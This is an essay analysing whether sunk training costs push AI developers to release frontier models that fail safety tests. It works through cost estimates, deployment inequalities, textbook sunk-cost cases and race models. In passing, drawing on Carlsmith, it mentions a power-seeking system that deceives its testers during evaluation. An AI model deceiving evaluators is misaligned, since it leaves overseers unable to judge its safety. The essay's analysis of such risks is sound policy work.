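# Sunk costs, escalation of commitment and the release of expensively trained AI models

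## What a training run costs and when the decision to release is made

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no available choice can recover. People tend to favour an option more when they have already spent more on it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. Organisations sometimes persist with a project, or put more into it, despite evidence that it is going badly, which researchers call escalation of commitment. Both ideas come from the study of human decisions in general, but they bear on artificial intelligence because developers now pay very large sums to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) and learn only afterwards how safe it is.

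Some people worry that a developer will be unable to hold back an expensive model because of what it has spent on training, even if its testers find the model dangerous and its managers have promised not to release dangerous models. They may accept that developers have delayed models before, but they doubt that a delay of some weeks tells us much about whether a company would withhold a model for years, especially one it has staked a great deal on.

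### From the first experiments to the release decision

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers carry out many runs, most of them small. Before the final run, a company experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests which ideas work and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) describe this earlier work in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the money and computing power going into AI.

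The final run comes next and produces the model that could go on sale. Its first and largest stage, pre-training, produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into something people can use: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets a reward for good results. Denain and Wu count all of this as the final run, and when a company releases both a base model and a tuned version, they count the base model only once. Developers test the model during training and more heavily at the end, and then someone has to decide whether to release it.

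By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has paid for the experiments and the training run and cannot get the money back. The worry about sunk costs is correct on that point. But one base model can support several products. Denain and Wu think it likely that where the companies they studied sold models without a public release, those models were either smaller than the public ones or made with a little extra training on the same base models. A company whose products share a base model can reject one version and still train the base model further and test it again.

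*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines deployment as the point where a system leaves the laboratory or test environment and gains real influence on the world, and adds that there isn't always a single such point. OpenAI, for example, gave some people early access to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and later offered wider but still limited access through an interface it controlled. Here deployment means putting a model to real use, inside or outside the developer, and release means deployment to outside users, whether the general public or a few selected customers. Withholding means not releasing a finished model, temporarily or permanently. A company can therefore withhold a model from every customer and still recover some of its investment by having its own engineers use it.

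### How much a run costs

People who state the worry often speak of a "multi-billion-dollar training run". Whether such a thing exists depends on what one counts.

The most careful public estimates are already a little old. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, looked at 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. For each they estimated the cost of the chips, servers and networking that the final run used up, plus electricity. Chips survive a training run, so the authors charged each run only for the value that the hardware lost while it was busy. They assumed that this value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. In simplified form:

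cost of hardware ≈ V × t × 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32 × V × t

where V is what the hardware was worth when training began and t is the length of the run in years. A run that occupies a cluster for three months thus costs about 8% of the cluster's value, before electricity.

On this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the hardware behind GPT-4 at $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run. The $40 million is sunk when the run ends, but most of the $800 million is not, because the same chips can train the next model or serve customers with the previous one, whatever OpenAI decides about GPT-4.

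Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, which Cottier and colleagues consider too high for companies with their own hardware or private rental deals. They also estimated the full development costs of four models, including experiments and research staff pay, and found that staff made up 29 to 49% of the total, counting company shares.

The paper became famous for its estimate that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). If that continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that a single run would cost close to that as early as 2024.

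More recent figures are somewhat below the trend line. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database, which as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. A tenfold rise over the forty months since GPT-4's release is a growth rate of about 2 times a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, also puts the cost of 2026 training programmes in the hundreds of millions and gives projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027, but its 2026 numbers rely on a consultancy's web page and deserve little weight. A new flagship does not always cost more to train than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while its overall research spending on compute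 rose.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the training cost of any closed model of 2026, meaning one whose developer keeps its parameters private. Developers don't publish these costs, and outsiders have less and less information to estimate them from.

### Where the billions go

The research around the final training run costs much more than the run itself. Denain and Wu compared the two costs for OpenAI and for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

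| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the computation behind each published model into hours of chip time, using an assumed efficiency, and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each period of spending to the models released about a quarter later. The estimates are very uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost MiniMax anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo family, the final runs' share of the company's research spending drops to about 12%. Three companies are also a small sample, and none of the figures cover 2026. Still, the three differ greatly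 in size and business, and at each of them most of the research money went to work other than the final runs.

The 9.6% at OpenAI comes to about $500 million and covers the final training runs for all the models the company released from that year's work, including GPT-4.5. On these estimates, no single final run can have cost more than that.

The remaining 90% has also been spent, but a company that withholds a model keeps what that money bought. Researchers learn from experiments which ideas work at scale, and they use that knowledge in the next model. Denain and Wu make a related point about rivals, who could copy a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost once they know what works. If the knowledge is worth that much to a competitor, it is surely worth something to the company that paid for it. Managers deciding whether to release a model may well overlook this and treat the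 whole programme as the cost of that one model.

Whole companies and their data centres involve much larger sums than single training runs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, a Hindustan Times report on the company's share-listing prospectus. That total covers serving customers as well as training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023. It also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

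A single training run may have cost more than $1 billion by now. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026. If half of that goes to research, which is a pure guess, and final runs still take a tenth of research spending, the year's final runs would cost $2.5 billion in total, and the largest might cost $1 billion. So "hundreds of millions, perhaps a billion" is a fair description of a frontier run in late 2026, while "multi-billion" fits a year's research or a data centre much better.

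Half a billion dollars is an enormous loss for almost any organisation, but it is about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. If managers judge past spending relative to the size of their company, the prospect of writing off a run may put less pressure on them to release the model than the headlines suggest, and less than it would have a few years ago at a smaller developer with a smaller run. If they respond to the absolute sum, the pressure has grown about tenfold since GPT-4.

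### What pulls a developer towards deployment

Carlsmith gives the most explicit account of how a developer comes to deploy a model that it should have kept back. He imagines a capable system that makes plans and would seek power in unintended ways once in use. He asks why anyone would deploy it when they could instead test it further, redesign or retrain it, or scrap the project.

His answer has two parts. The first is what the decision-makers believe about the system's safety, which depends on how hard they have looked for evidence and how good their tests are, on whether the system has deceived them during testing, on their past experience of such problems, and on how well they reason in general. The second is the costs and benefits they see in deploying, and he sorts these by whether the system turns out safe or unsafe. Beliefs then set the weight that each case gets. Carlsmith draws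 this as a diagram and calls it a toy model, but one can write it as an inequality. With p for the probability that the system is safe, a developer deploys when

p × V(safe) + (1 − p) × V(unsafe) > V(best alternative)

where each V is the value the developer sees in that outcome. Take some invented numbers. Let release be worth +10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is not, and let waiting be worth 0. The developer should then release only if p is above about 0.91. At 0.88 release has an expected value of −3.2, and at 0.93 it has +2.3. A slightly kinder reading of the same test results is enough to reverse the decision.

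Among the things that might pull decision-makers towards deployment, Carlsmith lists:

- profit
- power, for themselves, their company or their country
- the chance to help solve social problems
- prestige
- the thrill and momentum of scientific progress
- the need, real or perceived, to keep up with a competitor
- the wish to stop somebody else from deploying a comparable system first

Some of these incentives to release remain even if the system is unsafe, because a company might profit for a while before anything goes wrong, or expect to contain the damage. He weighs them against the risk that nobody buys an unreliable product, legal costs, damage to reputation, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for everyone else. The financial losses can also be large. He notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders,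 many times the cost of any known training run.

Carlsmith's list does not include money already spent. He may not have thought it important in April 2021, two years before GPT-4, when the largest runs would have cost under $10 million at the growth rate above. He also introduces the list with "might include", so the omission does not show that past spending has no effect. But there is a principled reason to leave it out. The developer has spent the money whether or not it deploys the model, so the same sum appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels.

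Real decision-makers may not disregard the money already spent on training. Some could count "not having wasted the run" as a benefit of release, an eighth item on the list. Others could let the spending affect their beliefs, so that the people who approved it read ambiguous test results as reassuring, and the amount spent would then not appear among the benefits. Carlsmith's "momentum" comes closest to either of these effects, but he means the excitement of finding out what a new system can do, which researchers on a cheap project can feel just as strongly.

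It is hard to tell from the outside whether sunk costs influence a release, because costly runs tend to yield more useful models. Carlsmith expects usefulness to be the main reason that dangerous systems are deployed. Systems that prove their worth in testing will be "increasingly difficult to resist deploying", he writes, above all where rivals are close behind. He imagines scientists keeping a genetically engineered species of chimpanzee, cleverer than humans, in a laboratory. With the right rewards, the chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies. If a pandemic broke out, people would want to use them, whatever the laboratory had spent.

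If developers repeatedly sold expensive models despite bad test results, either sunk costs or expected revenue could explain it, since those developers would also have had the most to gain from selling them. Separating the two explanations would require comparing two finished models with the same commercial prospects and test results, one of which had cost ten times as much to train as the other.

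## Why past spending should not count, and what finishing a run changes

Economists hold that if two companies' models differ only in what they cost, the companies should do the same thing with them.

### Costs that every option shares

Macmillan's *7.2 Costs That Do Not Matter for Decision Making*, a chapter from an economics textbook, uses a restaurant that is losing customers to explain why past spending should not count. The owner must choose between staying open and shutting down. If she stays open, she takes in money from meals and pays for staff and ingredients, and if she shuts down, both stop. The money she spent on advertising is gone either way, so it cannot make one choice better than the other. She should compare only future revenue and operating costs, whether she has already lost $1 or $1 million.

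The argument against counting past spending depends on the cost being the same whatever one does next, not on the money already being spent. Lumen Learning's accounting text *Irrelevant Information* extends it to future costs that don't differ between the alternatives. An AI company with a chip contract it cannot cancel will owe the rent whether or not it releases its newest model, so the unpaid bills are as irrelevant to the release decision as the paid ones. Decision theorists use the term "cancellation" for ignoring whatever is the same under all the options being compared. Some philosophers and economists argue that past spending can still be a good reason to go on, but most discussions of sunk costs start from this rule.

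Ignoring past spending can be painful. In the Macmillan chapter's example, a company has spent three years and $300 million on a specialised factory that nobody else would buy, and finishing it would take another six months and $50 million. Then a new and equally good technology appears. A factory for that would take six months and $40 million, though nothing from the old site could be reused. The company should abandon the old factory, because it can get an equally good one in the same time for $10 million less.

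A cost should count in a decision only until the money is spent. *Sunk Costs*, from a Macmillan textbook, gives the example of a car owner who has just paid $250 for brake pads when she learns that the whole brake system needs replacing, for $1,500. She could instead sell the car and add $1,600 to buy an equally good one. She should repair the car, since $1,500 is less than $1,600. Had she known about the brakes before buying the pads, the full repair would have cost $1,750, and she should have changed cars. Much of what follows applies the same reasoning to AI models, where the sums are larger.

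People usually bring up sunk costs to criticise somebody who carries on too long, but ignoring them can also justify carrying on. The film *Waterworld* went badly over budget in the 1990s, and the studio finished it anyway. The first Macmillan chapter gives the film's expected costs at three points, with expected revenue at $150 million throughout.

| Point in filming | Expected total cost ($m) | Already sunk ($m) | Profit on the whole film ($m) | Gain from carrying on ($m) |
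|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| A few months in | 140 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| After part of the set sank | 175 | 140 | −25 | 115 |

The last column, expected revenue minus the costs still to come, rises even as the film becomes a worse investment, because the studio has less left to spend to earn the same $150 million. The calculation leaves out marketing and takes the revenue forecast as given. The film actually took $88 million in the United States and about twice that abroad, and since studios keep about half, the studio's share was nearer $130 million. After the remaining production costs, that still left almost $100 million to set against marketing, so finishing was probably right. An outsider who saw only that the studio completed a film it knew would lose money might well have diagnosed a sunk-cost effect, but the decision can be explained without one.

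### The release decision as arithmetic

The same reasoning applies to a finished AI model. The figures below are hypothetical and in billions of dollars.

- V is what the developer gains from releasing the model if no disaster follows, compared with going on selling its older models.
- L is what the developer itself loses if a disaster does follow.
- q is the chance of a disaster.
- C is the cost of the training run.
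- S is the salvage value, meaning what the finished model is still worth to the developer if it does not release it.

Releasing is worthwhile if

(1 − q)V − qL > S

which is the same as

q < (V − S) / (V + L)

This is the inequality built from Carlsmith's toy model, with 1 − q replacing the probability that the system is safe. The right-hand side of the second line is the release limit, the highest risk at which the developer still gains by releasing.

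The cost of the run, C, does not appear in this comparison. Take two companies with V = 10, L = 40 and S = 0, one of which spent 1 on its run and the other 5. If q is 15%, releasing is worth 8.5 − 6 = 2.5 to both. After subtracting the cost of the run, the first company gains 1.5 on average and the second loses 2.5, but both do 2.5 better than if they had withheld. If q is 25%, releasing is worth −2.5 and both should withhold. The company that spent 5 should then accept a certain loss of 5, because releasing would raise its expected loss to 7.5.

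None of this means that finishing a run changes nothing. Before training starts, the developer has still to pay C, and a run of known risk is worth starting only if

(1 − q)V − qL > C

With V = 10, L = 40, C = 4 and S = 0, that requires q to be below 12%. Once the model exists, the developer gains by releasing it at any risk below 20%.

A sensible developer would not train a model it knew to carry a risk between 12% and 20%, but would release one it had already trained. It could end up with such a model through an honest mistake. Suppose it estimated the risk at 10% before training, for an expected profit of 1, and tests on the finished model then put the risk at 15%. The developer now wishes it had not begun, but releasing the model is worth 2.5, compared with nothing for withholding it. If its managers had promised beforehand to apply the 12% standard to the finished model, they would have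 a financial reason to break the promise, unrelated to any dislike of wasting money.

A higher training cost should lower the risk a developer accepts when starting a run, but it should not change the risk the developer accepts at release. If C rises to 8, the run is worth starting only if the risk is below 4%, but the release limit is still 20%. The gap between the two limits grows with cost, and so does the chance that outsiders will notice a company releasing a model it would not have set out to build.

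With S at zero, the starting limit is C/(V + L) below the release limit, or 8 percentage points in the illustration. The gap is probably smaller for real models, because a cost of 4 is well above any credible estimate for a single run. At a cost of 0.5, nearer to the hundreds of millions that frontier runs seem to cost, the starting limit is 19% and the release limit is 20%. Nobody can measure the risk of a disaster to within one percentage point.

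Economists have found a similar gap in ordinary industries, between the price at which a firm should enter a market and the price at which it should leave. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably and which must pay both to enter and to leave. The firm should enter at a price higher than its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and quit at a price lower than its running costs minus interest on the exit cost. Between those prices, an idle firm should stay idle and an active one should stay active. Dixit called this hysteresis and found it considerable even when sunk costs were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper that extends the result to a broader range of price movements, proves that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms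 put up with operating losses for years, which need not be a mistake given this gap.

Dixit's firms have a reason to stay in an industry because they would have to pay the entry cost again if they left and regretted it. The developer of a dangerous model mostly lacks this reason to go ahead with a release, because it can keep the parameters and release the model later without repeating the training run. The theory fits a company considering whether to give up frontier development altogether much better than one deciding whether to shelve a single product.

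### What a withheld model is still worth

So far S, the salvage value of an unreleased model, has been zero. With these numbers, each billion of salvage value lowers the risk that the developer will accept by two percentage points. The release limit therefore falls from 20% to 14% at S = 3. At S = 4, which equals the cost of the run, it falls to 12%, the same as the starting limit, so the range between the two limits disappears. At S = 5, the developer would make money on the run without releasing the model, and would release it only if the risk were below 10%.

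Only part of C was ever sunk, by the textbook definition. Macmillan's *Sunk Costs* has an exercise about an ice-cream truck that cost $8,000. If the owner can resell it at half price, her sunk cost is $4,000. Similarly, a run that cost 4 and left a model worth 3 to its developer has a sunk cost of 1. Dividing that 1 by V + L gives the gap between the starting limit and the release limit, which is two points.

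The most obvious source of salvage value is internal use, which might be worth a great deal to a developer whose main business is building the next model, though how much is hard to say. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives an estimate that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose the split, so the figure shows only that a withheld model would have plenty of in-house work to help with.

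A developer can also reuse the base model. This may save most of the computation in the final run if the danger came from the later stages of training, but less if it came from the base model's own abilities, such as designing weapons.

Selling to a few vetted customers counts as release in the sense used here. But a company often has to choose between these limited sales and a general release, and then the expected profit from the limited sales belongs on the S side. That profit may be much less than V, or a large part of V if the vetted customers are the ones who pay most.

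The first Macmillan chapter distinguishes ordinary equipment from specific capital, which has no use outside its original purpose. Its example is a space-themed restaurant. Other restaurants will buy the ovens, but hardly anybody wants booths shaped like the inside of a spaceship. A model that is too dangerous to release is even more specific and has no resale price, because selling it to another firm would be a release. Its salvage value therefore depends on what else the developer does. A company with a large research programme has a good use for the model, while a company that only sells access has almost none. On this account, the second company should find withholding harder, even if both spent the same.

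Scarce chips can also make withholding a model less costly by lowering V. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is short of compute and has more demand from customers than it can serve. If it withheld a model, it could use the chips set aside for that model to sell more of its existing ones. V measures the gain over doing that, so it is smaller than the new model's sales would suggest.

S needs a deduction for risk, though, because a model used only inside the company can still do damage. Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that when models help to build their successors, flaws might pass from one to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that counts the full value of internal use but ignores its risks will withhold models from the public more often, and use them more freely internally,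 than it should by its own standards.

### What the ability to withhold is worth

A developer rarely knows the risk before it trains the model. Suppose q is either 2% or 30%, with equal odds, and the developer learns which only after the run. The other values stay at V = 10, L = 40, C = 4 and S = 0. Release is worth 9.8 − 0.8 = 9 if q is 2%, and 7 − 12 = −5 if q is 30%.

| What the developer does in the bad case | Good case | Bad case | Average | After paying C |
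|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Releases anyway | 9 | −5 | 2 | −2 |

The run is worth starting only if the company really would withhold the model. A developer that would release it regardless expects to get back 2 for an outlay of 4, so it should not start. Being able to withhold the model adds 2.5 to the expected return, more than half of what the run costs.

A company that expects to release a model because it has spent so much on it, as people fear, has a poor reason to spend the money at all. If its managers justified the training run to their board on the assumption that they would shelve a bad model, they accounted for the possible write-off from the start. Drug companies work this way. According to Macmillan's *Sunk Costs*, only about one in five drugs tested on humans reaches the market, and revenue from the successes has to cover the cost of the rest.

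A developer that would withhold an unsafe model should start the run if the chance of a safe one is above 44%, while a developer that would release it anyway needs a chance of at least 64%. Runs between these thresholds make sense only for companies with the discipline to withhold an unsafe model. A company that wrongly believes it has that discipline will start too many runs.

All this assumes that tests reveal which case has come up. If they reveal nothing, the developer knows only that the average risk is 16%. Release is then worth 2, so the developer releases the model, but it should never have begun a run that costs 4. If tests catch the dangerous model four times in five and never raise a false alarm, the run is worth exactly what it costs. With weaker tests, it loses money on average. That is a demanding standard for tests of behaviour that nobody has seen before. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic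 S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. According to CBS News, Anthropic also conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

A company that dislikes its test results can wait instead of releasing the model now or dropping it. Pindyck, an economist at MIT writing about antitrust, points out that a firm investing under uncertainty gives up the option to wait for new information, and that the value of this option is part of the cost of investing. Releasing a model is that kind of investment. Suppose q is 15% after testing, so release today is worth 2.5. Suppose also that spending another 0.5 on safety work has an even chance of reducing the risk to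 2%, which would make release worth 9, and that the company will drop the model if the work fails. Waiting is then worth half of 9, less 0.5, which is 4. S is therefore in effect 4, and the company should wait even though 15% is below the 20% limit.

Waiting lowers a model's value because rivals catch up. If the delay cut V from 10 to 5, a repaired model would be worth 4.1 and waiting only about 1.5, and the company would do better to release at 15%. So the choice depends heavily on how fast the model loses value. This pressure to release comes from future losses, and it would be the same if the training run had been free.

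### Whose loss L is

L is the developer's own loss, and society's may be far larger. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where a firm that burns fuel pays for the fuel but not for most of the damage from the warming. A release can therefore be rational for the company that decides on it and very bad in expectation for everyone else.

Suppose a disaster would cost the developer 40 and the rest of the world another 360. At q = 5%, release is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 to the developer. But the world, counting the developer's gain and no other benefits, loses 20 − 9.5 = 10.5. Even if customers gained as much as the company, the total would still be slightly negative. The limits worked out above therefore show only when release is good for the company. A developer that applies them correctly, with no sunk-cost effect, can still release models that it should have kept back.

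A company's share prospectus is about L in this sense. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the filing covers catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents, but as possible costs to Anthropic. That is to be expected, since lawmakers designed the prospectus to warn investors. He proposes that the company file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products might do to other people. The gap he describes is real, though he has an interest in the proposal because he runs a register of such harms.

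Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX make L = 40 a reasonable figure for a serious accident that the company survives. If the company doesn't survive, L is what it was worth before the accident. CBS News put Anthropic's expected value on listing above $1 trillion. With V = 10 and L = 1,000, the release limit is about 1%. On this reckoning, a valuable company ought to be very cautious, provided its managers believe that one model could destroy it.

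Damage above that ceiling doesn't affect the owners, since they cannot lose more than the company, and if it has borrowed heavily, its lenders also absorb part of the loss. Insurance may not cover the rest. In a passage quoted by CBS News, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

Competition can remove even the developer's own loss from the calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do every kind of mental work that people can. The winner takes nearly everything, but a disaster ruins both players, whoever causes it. Each player bears the same loss from a disaster whether it moves first or second, so the loss cancels, as C does in the textbook argument.

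Suppose that a rival will certainly release an equally risky model, and that a second release adds no danger. A developer that withholds still faces the expected loss qL. It compares (1 − q)V − qL with S − qL, so L does not affect the choice. At q = 30% with S = 0, release is worth 7 more than withholding, whereas without the rival it was worth 5 less. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse. He proposes either a private liability equal to twice one player's loss, which is the two players' combined loss, or an agreement to share the prize.

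The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If a second release makes disaster more likely, some of L returns to the calculation. The result also requires that the loser get almost nothing. That may be true of Tan's hypothetical final race, but it does not describe the market of 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all failed to keep the lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model covers the period before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. Carlsmith is wary of this style of argument. He observes that drug companies also compete hard to be first but have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and liability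 keep standards high. The cost of the training run plays no part in this dispute.

### Why expensive models would be released more often anyway

Expected revenue and sunk costs could each lead developers to sell expensive models despite doubtful test results. The arithmetic shows how strongly expected revenue alone would push them to sell.

Companies don't choose the size of a run at random. They spend more when they expect to earn more. To be worth starting, a run must satisfy

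V > (C + qL) / (1 − q)

Suppose developers expect a 5% risk when they start, and keep L = 40 and S = 0. A run that costs 1 then needs an expected V of at least 3.2, and a run that costs 5 needs at least 7.4. At those two values, the developer of the cheap model should release it up to a risk of about 7%, and the developer of the expensive one up to about 16%. If tests put both models at 10%, the cheap one is withheld and the expensive one is released. This happens because withholding a model means giving up the earnings its developer hoped for. The past spending is a sign of how large those hoped-for earnings were, but it did not cause the different decisions.

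More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. At the second quarter's pace of about $46 billion a year, that share would be about $9 billion in three months, though it came from several models and some of it replaced sales of older ones. A final training run costs little by comparison, and a manager under pressure to release would be thinking about the revenue whether or not she also thought about the run.

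It can be hard to tell whether investors keep funding a company because of its prospects or because they can't bear to admit a loss. Macmillan's *Sunk Costs* describes Xoma, a biotechnology company that had spent nearly $1.1 billion since 1981 without making a profit on a drug of its own, yet investors kept funding it. The textbook's explanation is that Xoma had very promising technology and that shrewd investors ignore what they have already lost. That may be right, but investors who couldn't bear to admit a loss would have kept paying too, and the textbook gives no evidence to tell the two apart.

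A test of whether past spending affects release decisions would need two models whose costs differ for a reason unrelated to the expected gain. The sinking of the *Waterworld* set, for example, made the film more expensive without making more people want to see it. In AI, the comparison could involve a run that cost twice its budget because of faulty hardware, or a newer flagship that took less computation than its predecessor, as GPT-5 seems to have done. The test results would also have to be bad enough that the company should expect to lose by releasing the model, because otherwise it would release whether or not past spending influenced it. Companies keep training costs secret, so outsiders probably would not have recognised such a case even if one has already occurred.

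## Arguments that past spending can be a good reason

The textbook rule of ignoring sunk costs assumes that a decision-maker knows the future consequences of each option and can afford the best one. Some economists argue that real decisions often don't meet these conditions, and some philosophers argue that people may reasonably care about more than future consequences. Most of their examples concern theatre tickets, wars and unfinished projects. A finished AI model that has failed a safety test is a harder case, because releasing it could harm other people.

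Suppose, as before, that a developer gains V = 10 if a release goes well, loses L = 40 in a disaster, and has no other use for the model, so S = 0. The training run cost 4, and after the failed test the developer puts the risk of disaster at 25%. Release then has an expected value of −2.5, so the textbook advice is to withhold the model. Anyone who thinks the 4 already spent should count has to show why that advice is wrong.

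### What the spending reveals

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that a rational person may take past spending into account because it carries information, affects reputation, and limits the money and time that remain.

The argument about information applies to projects whose full cost nobody knows in advance. Gwern Branwen's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a 2007 version of the paper, in which the three economists consider a project's hazard, the chance that the next bit of spending will complete it. They think greater past spending usually means success is closer. A firm that has spent more has a better reason to continue if the hazard rises with spending, and a worse reason if it falls. Past spending is uninformative only when the hazard stays constant.

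Repairing a model that has failed a test is a project of this kind. Suppose one of five equally likely faults caused the failure, and each round of work checks one of them. The chance that the next round finds the fault rises from 20% at the start to 50% after three failures. But suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the model can't be fixed, and that if it can, each round has a 50% chance of success. The chance that the next round works is then 25% at the start, 17% after one failure, 10% after two and under 6% after three. If a repaired model is worth 9 and a round costs 0.5, the fourth round only breaks even, and the developer should stop after that. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) mention geologists who were less supportive of continuing a project the more dry wells it had already drilled.

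The argument is much weaker for the release itself. Once the training run is complete, the developer can test the model instead of inferring its abilities from its cost. In Baliga and Ely's theory, past spending is useful evidence for people who have forgotten why they began a project, because they can infer from a large outlay that they once expected a lot from it. In their experiment, participants generally became less willing to continue as sunk costs rose, and the usual sunk-cost effect appeared only when the experimenters limited what participants could remember. A company has less need to rely on cost, because it has its old forecasts on file and new test results. If cost is evidence of anything, it is evidence that the model is capable, which could make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

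Spending on safety is different because it can be a sound reason to doubt a failed test. Suppose a model carries a disaster risk of either 2% or 30%, and the test fails 80% of the risky models and 10% of the others. If earlier safety work had reduced the chance of a risky model to 10%, a failed test raises it to 47%. The average risk is then about 15%, below the 20% at which the developer should withhold the model. If the chance without that work had been 30%, a failed test raises it to 77% and the average risk to 24%, so the developer should withhold it. The reason for doubt comes from what the safety work found, though, and the amount spent is a poor substitute for those findings. A developer that suspects a false alarm can usually test again.

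### A reputation for finishing

A company that often drops its projects may struggle to attract partners, customers and staff. If the harm to the developer's reputation from withholding the model would exceed 2.5, releasing it becomes the better choice even at a 25% risk.

But developers also have a reputation for keeping their word, and many have said that they will not release models that fail their tests. In his lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1991) observes that announcing a principle makes departures from it easier to detect. A developer that has published its release rules therefore also risks its reputation if it releases a model that failed, especially if somebody leaks the test results. Whether the developer releases the model or withholds it, the loss lies in the future and depends on what the company promised. The loss would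 be the same if the model had been cheap to train and just as eagerly awaited.

### When the money has run out

Past spending can leave a company unable to afford a better model. Suppose a replacement run would cost 4 and produce a model worth 9 to release. Ignoring the delay, a developer that can pay for the run gains 5 by withholding the faulty model and starting again, so it should release the faulty one only if the risk is below 10%. A developer with no money left gains nothing by withholding, so it should release the model if the risk is below 20%. At a risk of 15%, the first developer should withhold and the second should release, even if both spent the same on the faulty model.

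This is the strongest of McAfee and colleagues' reasons when it comes to a finished model. However, it depends on how much money the company has left, so it would be just as strong if the company had lost the rest in a lawsuit. It also has a limit, because at a risk of 25% even the company with nothing left should withhold the model.

That changes if the company would have to close without the release. Its owners then get nothing by withholding the model and have nothing further to lose in a disaster, so release is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 to them, and it stays worthwhile unless disaster is certain. Past spending would then have given the owners a powerful reason to do something terrible for everyone else.

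One run is unlikely to bring a large developer to this point, because it costs little compared with the developer's other spending. Smaller developers are at greater risk. In principle, investors should be willing to lend 4 for a model worth 9, but they may not believe that forecast from a company whose last model has just failed its tests. Repairing the model may cost far less than a new run, so the argument applies only to a developer that can't afford even the repair.

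McAfee and colleagues make a similar point about time. As a project's remaining time shrinks, people have less time to recover the cost of trying something new, so they may rationally stick with what they have.

Heath (1995) argues that people set a budget, track what they spend against it and stop when it is gone, and a laboratory study with real money supported this. He thinks they escalate only when they have not set a budget or the expenses are hard to track. Stopping at the budget should limit escalation, but it could do harm here, because releasing a finished model requires little further spending, while repairing it requires more. The repair considered earlier, worth 4 after its cost of 0.5, is just as worthwhile if the run has already used up its whole budget. A manager who refuses to go over budget would skip the repair and would have to shelve the model or release it as it is.

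### Whether a release could redeem the sacrifice

The economists' arguments all appeal to future consequences, but the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a concern for the past itself. In *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), he argues that what people do now can affect what earlier efforts amounted to. In his example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), if other people made great sacrifices to achieve something valuable, one might prefer that they had not done so in vain. People who want to fight on in a war for the sake of the soldiers who have already died reason this way.

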